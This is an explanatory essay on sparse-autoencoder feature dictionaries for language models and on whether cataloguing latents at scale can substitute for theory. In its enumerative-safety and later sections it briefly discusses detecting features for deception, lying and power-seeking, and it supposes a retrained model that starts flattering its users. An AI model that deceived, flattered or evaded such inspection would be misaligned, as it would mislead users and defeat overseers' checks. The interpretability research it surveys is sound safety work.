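# Automated feature dictionaries: does cataloguing the insides of neural networks at scale explain them?

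## What a feature dictionary is and how large the catalogues have grown

A feature dictionary is a list of recurring components in the internal activity of a neural network, usually a language model. Researchers extract these components by training a second network on that activity. The largest dictionaries contain millions of components, and other language models write a short description of what each one responds to. Researchers disagree about whether this work explains how the network operates, gathers material for a later explanation, or substitutes a list for an explanation.

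### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for the token, called its activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that list has 4,096 entries. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which transforms the result token by token. Both sublayers add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which is the input to the next layer. Researchers can record activations at any of these points.

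The individual units of a network are its neurons. One way to label a neuron is to run a large amount of text through the model, note which passages make the neuron fire (take a high value), and write down what those passages have in common, but often they have nothing in common. If a neuron fires on both recipes and tax law, for example, the label "cooking" is of little use. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic when several unrelated contexts activate it, and they regard this as a central obstacle to reading neurons as concepts.

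The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". According to the hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, break this down into four claims: an activation is a combination of independent features; each feature is a direction, and the length along that direction gives the feature's strength; only a few features are active at any one time; and there are more features than dimensions. A well-known piece of evidence for the claim about directions comes from models that turn single words into lists of numbers, where the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man".

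When feature directions overlap, a network that reads one feature also picks up a trace of any other feature whose direction is close by. This interference stays low as long as few features are active together, which is why the hypothesis requires features to be sparse as well as to correspond to directions. Superposition would also account for the polysemantic neurons, because a neuron corresponds to one axis of the space and many feature directions will have some component along that axis. The hypothesis is not settled. He, Shu and colleagues acknowledge counterexamples in the literature but still consider it a valuable framework.

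### The sparse autoencoder

If networks do store features in this way, one would like to recover the directions from the activations alone. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with a single hidden layer that learns to reproduce its own input while using few of its hidden units. In the form that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe, an encoder turns an activation x of n numbers into a much longer list f of M numbers, and a decoder turns f back into an estimate x̂ of the activation:

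f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The matrices W and D and the constants b and c are learned in training. Each of the M hidden units is called a latent. Column i of D is latent i's direction, and the i-th number in f is how strongly that latent is active. The function σ sets most of the numbers in f to exactly zero, so x̂ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. In JumpReLU, the version Google DeepMind favours, σ keeps a latent's value if it exceeds that latent's own learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

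Training looks for the matrices that make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, ‖f‖₀ is the number of nonzero latents, and λ sets how much each active latent adds to the loss. Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the values in f instead of their number. That penalty is easier to optimise, but it also shrinks the values of the latents that stay active. TopK SAEs use no penalty. They keep the K largest values, set the rest to zero, and minimise only the reconstruction error.

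A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose a dictionary has three directions of length one, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is x = (1.2, 1.6). This activation equals both 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂ and 2d₃. Both descriptions have zero error, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and λ for the second, so the loss is lower with d₃ alone. A simple encoder can find this description. If the rows of W are the same three directions and b is zero, then Wx = (1.2, 1.6, 2.0), and a threshold of 1.8 for every latent leaves f = (0, 0, 2). With c also zero, the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which is the original activation.

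Without d₃ in the dictionary, keeping both d₁ and d₂ adds a penalty of 2λ, while keeping only d₂ adds a penalty of λ and leaves an error of 1.2² = 1.44. When λ exceeds 1.44, the loss is lower if the SAE drops the first coordinate. What a dictionary omits therefore depends partly on the λ its makers chose.

The same arithmetic shows why a latent need not be a feature. Suppose that the network represents "French" along d₁ and "legal text" along d₂, and that x comes from a French contract. The SAE describes x by a single active latent, d₃, which anyone reading the passages would label "French legal text". This compresses the activation very well, but the network has no such feature. It has two separate features that happened to occur together. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions, which can be observed, "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the model is hypothesised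 to have. They also list as an open problem whether SAEs trained on real models learn spurious compounds of independent features for the sake of sparsity, as researchers have seen them do in toy models.

Real dictionaries are far larger. In Gemma Scope 2, a collection that McDougall and colleagues document, each dictionary has about 16,000 to a million latents, with training targets of 10 to 150 active latents on an average token. Each ordinary SAE covers one recording point in one layer, so a model with dozens of layers needs dozens of SAEs. Developers usually check a dictionary in two ways. They measure how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction misses, and they replace the real activation with the reconstruction while the model is running to see how much worse the model predicts the next token. Neither check tests what the latents mean, and McDougall and colleagues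 say the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

A close relative, the transcoder, learns to produce an MLP sublayer's output from its input, using the same kind of sparse hidden layer. Because it approximates a step of the computation instead of reconstructing a state, researchers prefer it for tracing circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation.

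### From latent to catalogue entry

Training gives each latent a number and a direction but no name. To label a latent, researchers collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and ask a language model to state briefly what they share. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team on its own dictionaries, describes this procedure. A model can then score the label by using it to predict where the latent fires. For example, latent 26326 in a dictionary for an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B is labelled "mentions of support resources" on Neuronpedia, the public website that hosts most of the open dictionaries. GPT-4o mini wrote that label. A Neuronpedia entry also shows the passages, the output tokens that the latent promotes, and how often it fires. A catalogue is a dictionary together with its labels, passages and scores.

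### From thousands of neurons to millions of latents

Catalogues of this kind predate the SAE, and the first ones covered vision networks. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues published Network Dissection, a method that compares each unit's response in a vision network with images in which people have marked known concepts, and names the unit after the best match. OpenAI's *Microscope*, released in April 2020, covered every significant layer and neuron of eight vision networks. Its entries consisted of pictures, and visitors had to work out the concept themselves. InfoQ's *OpenAI Microscope* (2020) lists visualisations of what a neuron responds to, images from the data that make it fire strongly, and plots of its response to families of synthetic images.

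By 2023 a language model could write explanations of neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* released GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". OpenAI reported that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did, and Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

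If superposition is right, neurons were hard to label partly because no short label can fit a unit that responds to unrelated things. Later in 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* tried SAE latents instead, splitting a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into about 4,000 latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a later study from the research group EleutherAI, found latents much more interpretable than neurons.

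Dictionaries then grew from 4,000 latents to 34 million in under a year, a factor of more than 8,000. In May 2024 Anthropic presented dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million latents for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Within weeks, OpenAI announced a similar result for GPT-4 with 16 million, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog. Both models were closed, so nobody outside the two companies could compare the dictionaries with the activations they came from.

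The open releases of 2024 expanded by covering every layer of a model. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope did this for the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), with dictionaries of 16,000 to 256,000 latents and, for some layers only, up to a million. In October, He, Shu and colleagues, a group around Fudan University, released Llama Scope, a set of 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. They trained dictionaries of two sizes, 32,000 and 128,000 latents, at four positions (one of them using a transcoder) in each of the model's 32 layers, for a total of about 21 million latents.

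The number of latents in a release measures effort and coverage, but it doesn't estimate how many distinct features the network has. Llama Scope's 21 million latents describe a single model many times over, at neighbouring points and at two levels of detail, and EleutherAI's study found that SAEs trained on nearby layers of the residual stream are highly similar. When McDougall and colleagues first tried to build a multi-layer dictionary from single-layer ones, they kept selecting latents from different layers that stood for roughly the same concept, and they had to devise a method to skip the duplicates.

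### Gemma Scope 2, Neuronpedia and the releases of 2026

On 19 December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the pretrained and chat-tuned versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs and transcoders with 16,000 and 256,000 latents. Four layers of each model, spaced from 25 to 85 per cent of the way through, also have residual-stream SAEs with a million latents. The release also includes crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but describe several layers at once, with up to a million latents.

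Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes what is, to the lab's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. It reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The ten Gemma models have fewer than 90 billion parameters in total, so the tools have more than ten times as many parameters as the models they describe. However, the tools are many separate dictionaries, and nobody would use them all at once.

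Most of these dictionaries can be read on Neuronpedia. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data and code from OpenAI. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it soon became a game, with pixel art and leaderboards, in which players wrote explanations for neurons. They submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin gave up the game, which served one narrow research question, and turned the site into a service where researchers could host and search their dictionaries. Its supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic.

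When Lin made the site's code open source in March 2025, the site held more than 60 million latents and similar objects from 11 models, and more than 50 million explanations. Roughly five in six of these objects therefore had an explanation, or fewer if some had more than one. In January 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced the addition of more than 64 million latents from Gemma Scope 2, with explanations for some models still to come. These are only some of Gemma Scope 2's latents. According to the table in McDougall and colleagues' paper, its 120 million-latent SAEs (five model sizes, two versions, four layers and three levels of sparsity) alone hold around 120 million latents in total.

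Neuronpedia now lists 40 models, offers more than five terabytes of data, and advertises a search over 50 million latents and other vectors. These figures count different things, so they can't be added together. Labels can also change while the dictionaries stay the same. For example, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, the site replaced many of its Gemma Scope labels in November 2025, using a new prompt designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

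The releases of 2026 have so far been smaller. Qwen-Scope, released in May, has 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. It covers every layer, but only the residual stream. Each dictionary has between 32,000 and 128,000 latents, for a total of about 37 million latents. He, Wang and colleagues described a set in June for the chat-tuned versions of three smaller Qwen3 models, with at most 65,000 latents per dictionary, and promised to release the weights in the following months.

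Labels for the new dictionaries lag far behind. By mid-May, Neuronpedia had added one middle layer of Qwen-Scope for each of three models, which is less than 1 per cent of the latents. Cost is one likely reason. Lin and Chanin (2026) remark in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that labels from a frontier model can be expensive and that scoring them costs even more. Interest has also moved away from SAEs. Lin and Chanin's post is mainly about a pair of models that translates an activation directly into sentences and back, and later posts on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, have headlines about attention heads and other methods, with new SAEs as an addition.

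Few of the releases came with a count of labels, hence the gaps in the last column below.

| Date | Catalogue | Model studied | Entries | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | OpenAI Microscope | eight vision networks | every significant neuron | pictures, no text |
| 2023 | OpenAI's neuron explanations | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | all |
| 2023 | Anthropic, *Towards Monosemanticity* | one-layer language model | about 4,000 latents | – |
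| May 2024 | Anthropic's dictionaries | Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | 1, 4 and 34 million latents | – |
| June 2024 | OpenAI's dictionaries | GPT-4, one layer | 128,000, 1 million and 16 million latents | – |
| 2024 | Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B) | 16,000 to 1 million latents per dictionary | – |
| October 2024 | Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 or 128,000 per dictionary, about 21 million in all | – |
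| December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | 16,000 to 1 million per dictionary, over 64 million on Neuronpedia | incomplete in January 2026 |
| May 2026 | Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32,000 to 128,000 per dictionary, about 37 million in all | under 1 per cent on Neuronpedia in May 2026 |

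## The case that data at scale can do the work of theory

People want a theory of neural networks mainly to predict what a network will do. If they could make those predictions from a large enough catalogue of latents, the lack of a theory would matter much less. The idea that enough data can make up for a missing theory is older than the sparse autoencoder, and its best-known statement is about science in general.

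### Anderson's essay and a more careful version

In June 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of the magazine *Wired*, published "The End of Theory: The Data Deluge Makes the Scientific Method Obsolete". A hostile reply, Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), reproduces the core of his essay. Scientists, Anderson writes, form models of how the world works, mostly in their heads, and experiments then confirm or falsify them. Anderson thought that very large databases had made this procedure unnecessary. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves" is one of the lines that Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, quote from him. His argument comes to this:

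1. In a large enough body of data, statistical algorithms find correlations that predict new cases.
2. Prediction is what the users of science need.
3. So scientists can drop their models of causes, which are usually wrong anyway.

History offers good support for the claim that people can predict from correlations without a theory. Some of the evidence comes from Calude and Longo, who reject Anderson's conclusion. By about 1200 some astronomers could reliably predict solar eclipses from regularities in earlier observations. In the tenth century Chinese doctors noticed that a mild smallpox infection could prevent more serious illness, and they later successfully inoculated large numbers of people. Newton's laws and the study of microbes came centuries later.

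The claim that users need only prediction is weaker. Calude and Longo discuss a survey of 56,000 students at the University of Illinois, in which heavier drinkers had lower grades. As long as this pattern holds, anyone can use it to guess a student's grades. Prediction is enough for eclipses because nobody is trying to change them, but a university that wants to raise grades by discouraging drinking has to know whether drinking causes the low grades. Hangovers may make students miss classes, but students who are already failing may also drink to forget it, in which case the policy would achieve little.

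Anderson himself may not have believed the whole argument. He credited Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, with saying that one can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig replies in *All we want are the facts, ma'am* that he never said this and that the claim is silly. He adds that when he asked Anderson about the essay later that summer, Anderson told him, "I was going for a reaction."

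Norvig's position is close enough to Anderson's to explain the confusion. He asks why, if every model is going to be wrong, a person should derive one laboriously when a computer could learn one quickly from data. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) develop this argument for problems that involve people, such as understanding language. They write that short formulas like F = ma have not solved such problems, and that it is better to accept the complexity and let algorithms build models from large amounts of noisy data. They also conclude from speech recognition and machine translation that memorising is a good policy for anyone with a lot of training data.

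This argument opposes short, elegant theories, but not models. Norvig's example is a spelling corrector, which needs no rules from linguists but does assume that a word depends on the words just before it, that word frequencies stay the same over time, and that small misspellings are more common than large ones. Even someone who sees 513 heads in 1,000 coin tosses and expects about half of future tosses to be heads is assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold doesn't affect the coin.

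Language models are the best evidence for this careful version, because nobody wrote down the grammar they follow. But their success also created the problem that feature dictionaries address, since a trained network predicts text very well and its makers cannot explain it. Norvig thinks Anderson should have centred his essay on how hard it can be to work out everything that a complex model implies.

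### Enumerative safety

Applied to neural networks, the argument would be that a big enough catalogue lets users check a network for whatever worries them without a theory of how it works. The hard question is what the network will do with prompts that nobody has tried. Users don't need a catalogue to find out what it does with one particular prompt, because they can just run the model.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, explains why this matters for safety. Developers would like to be able to claim that a model will never lie, or never manipulate its users. Machine learning normally measures averages over a known range of inputs, and an average doesn't guarantee anything about the worst case on an unfamiliar input. Checking the network's internal states one by one is also hopeless. Even if each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation of Llama 3.1 8B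 could take only two values, there would be 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible activations, a number with more than 1,200 digits. But if these activations are all combinations of a few million features, an inspector could go through the features instead.

Researchers call this hope enumerative safety. It goes back to Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of superposition in very small networks. In its simplest form, an inspector lists every feature of a network and checks that none of them does a forbidden thing. Let F be the set of features that the network has and L the set of features on the list. The inspection can establish that

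for every f in L, f is harmless.

The safety claim is that

for every f in F, f is harmless.

The claim follows from the inspection only if the list includes every feature in the network. A few missing features may barely affect an estimate of an average, but any one of them could disprove a claim that something never happens. If a network has a billion features and the list covers 99 per cent of them, ten million remain unchecked.

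Even a complete list of features would not be enough, because the presence of a feature is rarely a problem in itself. A model that can follow a detective novel has to represent deception somehow. The Anthropic study therefore considers more limited claims, such as that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits. To check such a claim, an inspector also needs to know how the features are connected and which connections are dangerous. A million latents form about 500 billion pairs, and deciding which of them to worry about requires at least a small theory of how deception would work in a network.

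A complete list also depends on assumptions about how networks store information. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes two in a personal essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Everything the network computes would have to pass through directions in activation space, and each direction would need a meaning that a person can understand in isolation. The author doubts both. A program that repeats a step ten times may keep a counter that corresponds to nothing in its input or output. A network might have such counters too, and labels based on passages of text would miss their purpose. A network might also play chess without any feature to list for the rule that governs knights, because the rule is implicit in many small dispositions that together produce legal moves.

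Completeness in a weaker sense is easy to achieve. The essay's author credits Leo Gao of OpenAI with observing that a wide enough SAE could learn one latent for every data point. A less extreme dictionary may still fill up with compounds like the "French legal text" latent. If a network has three features for colour and three for shape, nine entries such as "red circle" and "blue square" account for every picture without including any of the network's six features.

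### What Anthropic's researchers expect

Olah calls the hope of listing features "a vague, highly speculative idea" and says it has a significant chance of failing. He also sees the list as a foundation for theory rather than a replacement for it. He hopes that features will turn out to form families, that the same features will recur in different networks, and that small circuits will one day explain large regularities in how models improve with scale.

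In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the list for Claude 3 Sonnet covers at most about 3 per cent. These figures are Anthropic's guesses and count latents as features, but they imply that nobody was close to the complete list that enumerative safety requires.

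Amodei then asks what use it would be to know every concept and circuit in a model. His answer is a diagnostic test, like a brain scan, with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Such a test can be useful even if the catalogue is incomplete, just as doctors use scans that miss some tumours, as long as they know roughly how many. One can measure that error rate only on cases where the answer is already known.

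Amodei therefore accepts part of Anderson's argument, since he thinks a reliable detector would be worth having even if nobody could fully explain the model. But he doesn't say that such detectors make theory unnecessary, and much of his optimism comes from work on circuits, which tries to find mechanisms. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* leaves open whether any individual firmly holds the view that a large enough catalogue would completely describe a model. It does suggest that some people hold this view, and that many research plans make sense only if it is true. That doesn't show that anyone in the field has declared theory to be over.

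### Patterns that come from size alone

Calude and Longo object to Anderson on mathematical grounds. They point out that some patterns must appear in any sufficiently large database, whatever the data are about. This follows from Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics whose simplest result is that any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers.

The proof starts with any one of the six, say Anna. She must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three of them. Suppose she knows Ben, Carla and Dev. If any two of them know each other, those two and Anna are three mutual acquaintances. Otherwise, Ben, Carla and Dev are three mutual strangers. The same reasoning works, with the roles swapped, if Anna knows none of the three. It would also work if coin tosses had decided who knows whom.

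Ramsey's theorem extends this to larger patterns. For any whole numbers b, n and c, there is a size γ such that any set of at least γ items meets the following condition. However its groups of n items are sorted into c classes, the set contains b items whose groups of n all fall into the same class. At the party, b is 3, n is 2, c is 2 and γ is 6. If the classes stand for kinds of correlation, every large enough database contains a regular pattern among b items, even if the data are random. Such a pattern gives no reason to expect that it will continue. Calude and Longo go further, concluding that most correlations in very large databases are spurious.

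The theorem alone does little to undermine a catalogue of latents. If someone marks every pair among a million latents as either "often active together" or "not often active together", a standard bound on Ramsey numbers guarantees a group of twelve in which every pair has the same mark, and those twelve may well be unrelated. So meaningless patterns must exist, but it doesn't follow that they outnumber the meaningful ones in a catalogue of this size.

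Ordinary chance does more damage. Suppose that a team wants to know which latents are involved in lying. It records a million latents while a model writes true and false statements, and it counts a latent as a hit if a difference that large between the two sets would arise by chance with a probability below 0.001. If no latent has anything to do with lying, the expected number of hits is still

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000.

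Some of these thousand latents will probably have labels such as "secrets" or "hesitation", and a reader looking for a story will be able to make one from them. If twenty latents really are involved and the test catches them all, they make up only about 2 per cent of the hits.

### Fresh data and intervention

The usual remedy is to retest the hits on data that were not used to find them. On a fresh set of statements, at the same threshold, about one of the thousand false hits should survive, along with most of the twenty real ones if the second test is sensitive enough. A team can also set a stricter threshold from the start. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives 0.00000005, which keeps the chance of any false hit below 5 per cent but misses weaker effects. New data are easy to get, because the model can produce more statements on request. But a reserved set loses its value if the team keeps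 reusing it and adjusting its methods to the results. Amodei similarly argues that developers who repeatedly use interpretability results to change a model gradually spoil those results as an independent check.

Testing on new data rules out chance correlations, but a correlation that holds up can still mislead. Olah gives an example from vision models, where the layers just before a dog-head detector already contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Training a simple classifier on one of those layers will therefore produce a "dog detector" that keeps working on new photographs, even though the layer may not represent dog heads as such.

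In such cases, researchers can set a latent to zero or raise its value, rerun the model with everything else unchanged, and compare the outputs. If a latent contributes to lying, changing it should affect whether the model lies, but if it merely accompanies lying, changing it should make little difference. When Anthropic amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Such results need careful interpretation, because a very large change may push the network into a state that no ordinary text produces.

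An interpretability team can rerun a model a thousand times in an afternoon, but most observational sciences have nothing comparable. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth was slower in countries whose public debt exceeded 90 per cent of GDP. The figure entered policy debates in the United States and Europe. As Calude and Longo recount, critics pointed out that slow growth might cause high debt, and the finding later failed to replicate. Economists cannot rerun a country's history with less debt to see whether its growth changes.

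Intervention also helps with rare events, which Calude and Longo raise in a separate argument. By Kac's lemma, the average time certain deterministic systems take to return to a given set of states is one divided by the probability of that set. If a state depends on ten independent quantities, each in the right range a tenth of the time, its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ and the average wait is ten billion steps. A dangerous combination of latents could take about as long to appear in test data, but researchers can set it by hand if they have thought of it.

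This reply is a strong defence of large catalogues, but it gives up Anderson's claim that correlation is enough. Switching off a latent to see whether the lying stops tests a hypothesis about a cause, a method Anderson declared obsolete. That leaves the more modest position that people might be able to control networks with a very large stock of small causal facts, collected by machine, without ever having a general theory that connects them.

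### AI systems as readers of the catalogue

Nobody can read a catalogue of this size. At ten seconds per entry, one person would need about 47 years of full-time work to read the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Theories are valuable partly because people can use them without going through millions of separate facts. Norvig remarks that F = ma is so simple that people can apply it to falling objects, planets and spacecraft.

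An AI system might not need the facts in such a compact form. It could search every entry for a given behaviour, propose interventions, carry them out and report which latents mattered. Norvig already allows for a theory so complex that even its discoverer does not fully know it, and there is no obvious reason why only people should be able to use one. This makes the objection that no human can read the catalogue much weaker. But an AI reader still cannot look up a feature that the dictionary lacks, and if it relies on the labels, it will repeat the mistakes of the language model that wrote them.

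Trust is a further difficulty. Olah compares automated interpretability to the four colour theorem, whose computer-assisted proof no one can follow in full by hand. The comparison is too favourable to feature dictionaries. The computer in that proof checked a finite list of cases that mathematicians had shown to be sufficient, using a rule that could be stated exactly. A feature dictionary may have gaps, and "dangerous" has no exact definition. Olah also worries about using AI to audit the safety of AI, because the auditor may fail in the same circumstances as the other safeguards.

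He would prefer interpretability that people can do without AI, but he accepts that this may not be enough. As a compromise, he suggests that AI speed up the research while people verify the important parts. Interventions suit this arrangement well because a small team could repeat the hundred experiments on which an AI system's conclusion depends, whereas no person can recheck a million judgements about labels.

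## The case that cataloguing prepares the ground for theory

A person can reject Anderson's claim and still think the catalogues are worth building. On this view, a catalogue of latents gives later theorists material they would otherwise lack, even though it doesn't explain the network itself. Historians and philosophers of biology have developed this idea in the most detail, and since 2020 several neural network researchers have made similar claims about their own field.

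### Collecting as a way of comparing

The historian Bruno Strasser (2012) argues in *Collecting Nature* that experimental biologists went on depending on collections after around 1900, when they are usually said to have taken over from the naturalists who collected and classified. One of his examples is Frederick Sanger, who determined the first protein sequence, that of ox insulin. This sequence alone did not show which part of the molecule mattered for its function. Sanger worked that out by sequencing insulin from several other species and looking for the regions that had stayed constant during evolution.

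Collectors make such comparisons possible by reducing each object to a few properties, such as its skin or bones, in a standard format. A researcher can't observe a stuffed bird living in its forest, but can lay it beside a thousand others. Strasser calls collections "relational systems" because their value lies in the relations between the objects as well as in the objects themselves. The number of relations grows faster than the collection. Ten specimens form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

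The makers of a feature dictionary do something similar. An SAE reduces an activation to a few active latents, and Neuronpedia displays every latent in the same format, so readers can investigate questions they couldn't answer from a single entry. For example, a researcher can learn little about how a model handles dates from the label "Tuesday", but with the directions of all seven weekday latents, they can check whether neighbouring days lie closer together than distant ones. However, Strasser reserves the word "collection" for things that people believe to be related in nature and not only in the researcher's mind. If most latents were compounds like "French legal text", comparing them would mainly reveal how the SAE divides up activations.

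Strasser's main example of a modern collector is Margaret Dayhoff, a physical chemist who published the first edition of her *Atlas* of protein sequences in 1965. Experimenters addressed her as a "compiler" or "librarian", and a society of biologists refused her membership because, one member wrote, the *Atlas* was not her own research. But the work required a good deal of theory. To line up two sequences of different lengths, for instance, Dayhoff had to insert gaps, and every gap implied an assumption about how the proteins had evolved. By comparing all the sequences she had, she developed the idea of superfamilies, groups of similar proteins that descend from a single ancestor. From 1974 she arranged the *Atlas* by superfamily. Neuronpedia still files its latents by model, layer and number, an order that doesn't reflect how the latents are related.

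In the later book *Collecting Experiments*, Strasser describes today's reliance on databases as a meeting of the museum and the laboratory. Feature dictionaries fit this description well because a researcher can pick a latent out of the catalogue, like a specimen from a museum collection, and then experiment on it by amplifying it in a running model.

### Data that strangers can use

In 2012 a journal of the history and philosophy of biology devoted an issue to data-driven research. Strasser's commentary for it, *Data-driven sciences* (2012), traces a line from wonder cabinets to electronic databases. The issue's editorial, *Making sense of data-driven research in the biological and biomedical sciences*, by the philosopher Sabina Leonelli (2012), reports that Strasser thought three things were new: the people who analyse the data come from different disciplines than the people who produce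 them, the analysis relies heavily on statistics, and the data come from the laboratory instead of the field. Feature dictionaries share the reliance on statistics and the artificial setting. They have attracted fewer people from other disciplines, since most of their users are interpretability researchers.

Strasser's list does not include sheer quantity, and Leonelli notes that the contributors were not very impressed by it. In her view, scale matters when it changes how scientists divide their work and reuse one another's data. She studies "data journeys", the routes data take from where they are produced to where others use them as evidence. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science (MPIWG), where she worked on a book about these journeys, says that people have to order, label and package data before the data can travel and become knowledge.

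Packaging includes a record of where the data came from. Suppose a lawyer searches a dictionary of 16,000 latents for "deception" and finds nothing. The model may have no such feature, the dictionary may be too small to include it, or the dictionary's makers may have trained it on text with few lies. To choose between these explanations, the lawyer needs to know the training text, the layer, the dictionary's size and the sparsity penalty. Someone who relies on a label also needs to know which model wrote it and from which passages.

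Leonelli also argues that research that starts from data still involves hypotheses. Biologists who interpret genomic data rely on theories of how genes work and on experience with the instruments. Similarly, everyone who uses a feature dictionary adopts its makers' assumptions about how networks store features. This need not be a defect. Leonelli cites a study by Staffan Müller-Wille and Isabelle Charmantier of how Carl Linnaeus coped with the flood of new species in the eighteenth century. The genus, later a basic unit of biological classification, began as a placeholder that Linnaeus slowly filled with information. The word "feature" may be a similar placeholder in the study of networks until someone finds a precise definition.

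### Experiments without a prediction

Dictionaries also suit what philosophers call exploratory experimentation, which does not test a hypothesis stated in advance. Several philosophers, including Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian, independently introduced the term in the 1990s. Steinle at first gave theory no part in such experiments, but many philosophers now accept that theory can guide them.

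*Varieties of Exploratory Experiment* (2007) summarises Burian's main case study, Jean Brachet's research on nucleic acids. Brachet and his co-workers disturbed the normal operation of cells and looked for correlations between where and when nucleic acids were present and the changes that followed. A researcher who amplifies latents one at a time and records how the output changes is doing much the same. Burian later argued that molecular biology may have a special need for exploration because the systems that regulate a cell are products of a contingent history. If so, nobody could deduce them from general principles alone. The argument also applies to trained networks, whose internal mechanisms depend on the training data and a random starting point.

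*Exploratory Experiments* (Franklin, 2005) points out that instruments can also push scientists towards exploration, especially "wide" instruments, which measure many things at once. A microarray, for example, records the activity of thousands of genes in one experiment. A biologist who can measure only one gene at a time needs a hypothesis to decide which gene to measure. With a microarray, it is more efficient to measure them all and see what turns up. Background theory still helps scientists decide what is worth measuring, but it doesn't predict the result.

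An SAE lets researchers check many concepts at once. Suppose a company trains a chat model on medical advice and then notices that the model has also begun to flatter its users. The company could investigate with probes, simple classifiers that each detect one concept in the activations. Testing 500 concepts this way takes 500 sets of labelled examples, and someone has to think of each concept first. With an SAE's dictionary, the company can run the original and retrained models on the same conversations and list the latents whose activity changed most, including ones nobody suspected. It then has to retest those latents on new conversations.

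The comparison with microarrays has an important limit. Genes exist whether or not anyone measures them, and biologists know which gene each spot on a microarray stands for. By contrast, training an SAE creates the latents that the SAE then measures. A wide SAE can therefore give a team many unexpected results without showing that any of them concerns a real part of the network.

### Interpretability as a natural science

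The best-known proposal of this kind from within the field is *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on vision networks by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI. *Zoom In* observes that interpretability researchers did not agree on what they were studying or how to judge the results. Some wanted benchmarks and others wanted studies with users. The essay suggests natural science as another model, in which researchers treat a network somewhat like an organism and make falsifiable claims about it. For example, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

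Olah and colleagues make three claims that they call speculative: features are the basic units of networks, weights connect them into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They call the last claim universality. If it were true in the strongest sense, they write, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features", observed and catalogued across models. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year.

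In 2020 the evidence for universality was thin, and Olah and colleagues describe their own as anecdotal. They had found two kinds of simple detector in four well-known vision networks. One responds to curves, and the other to places where fine detail meets a smooth or blurred area. They thought universality was probably true but could not say whether these detectors were typical.

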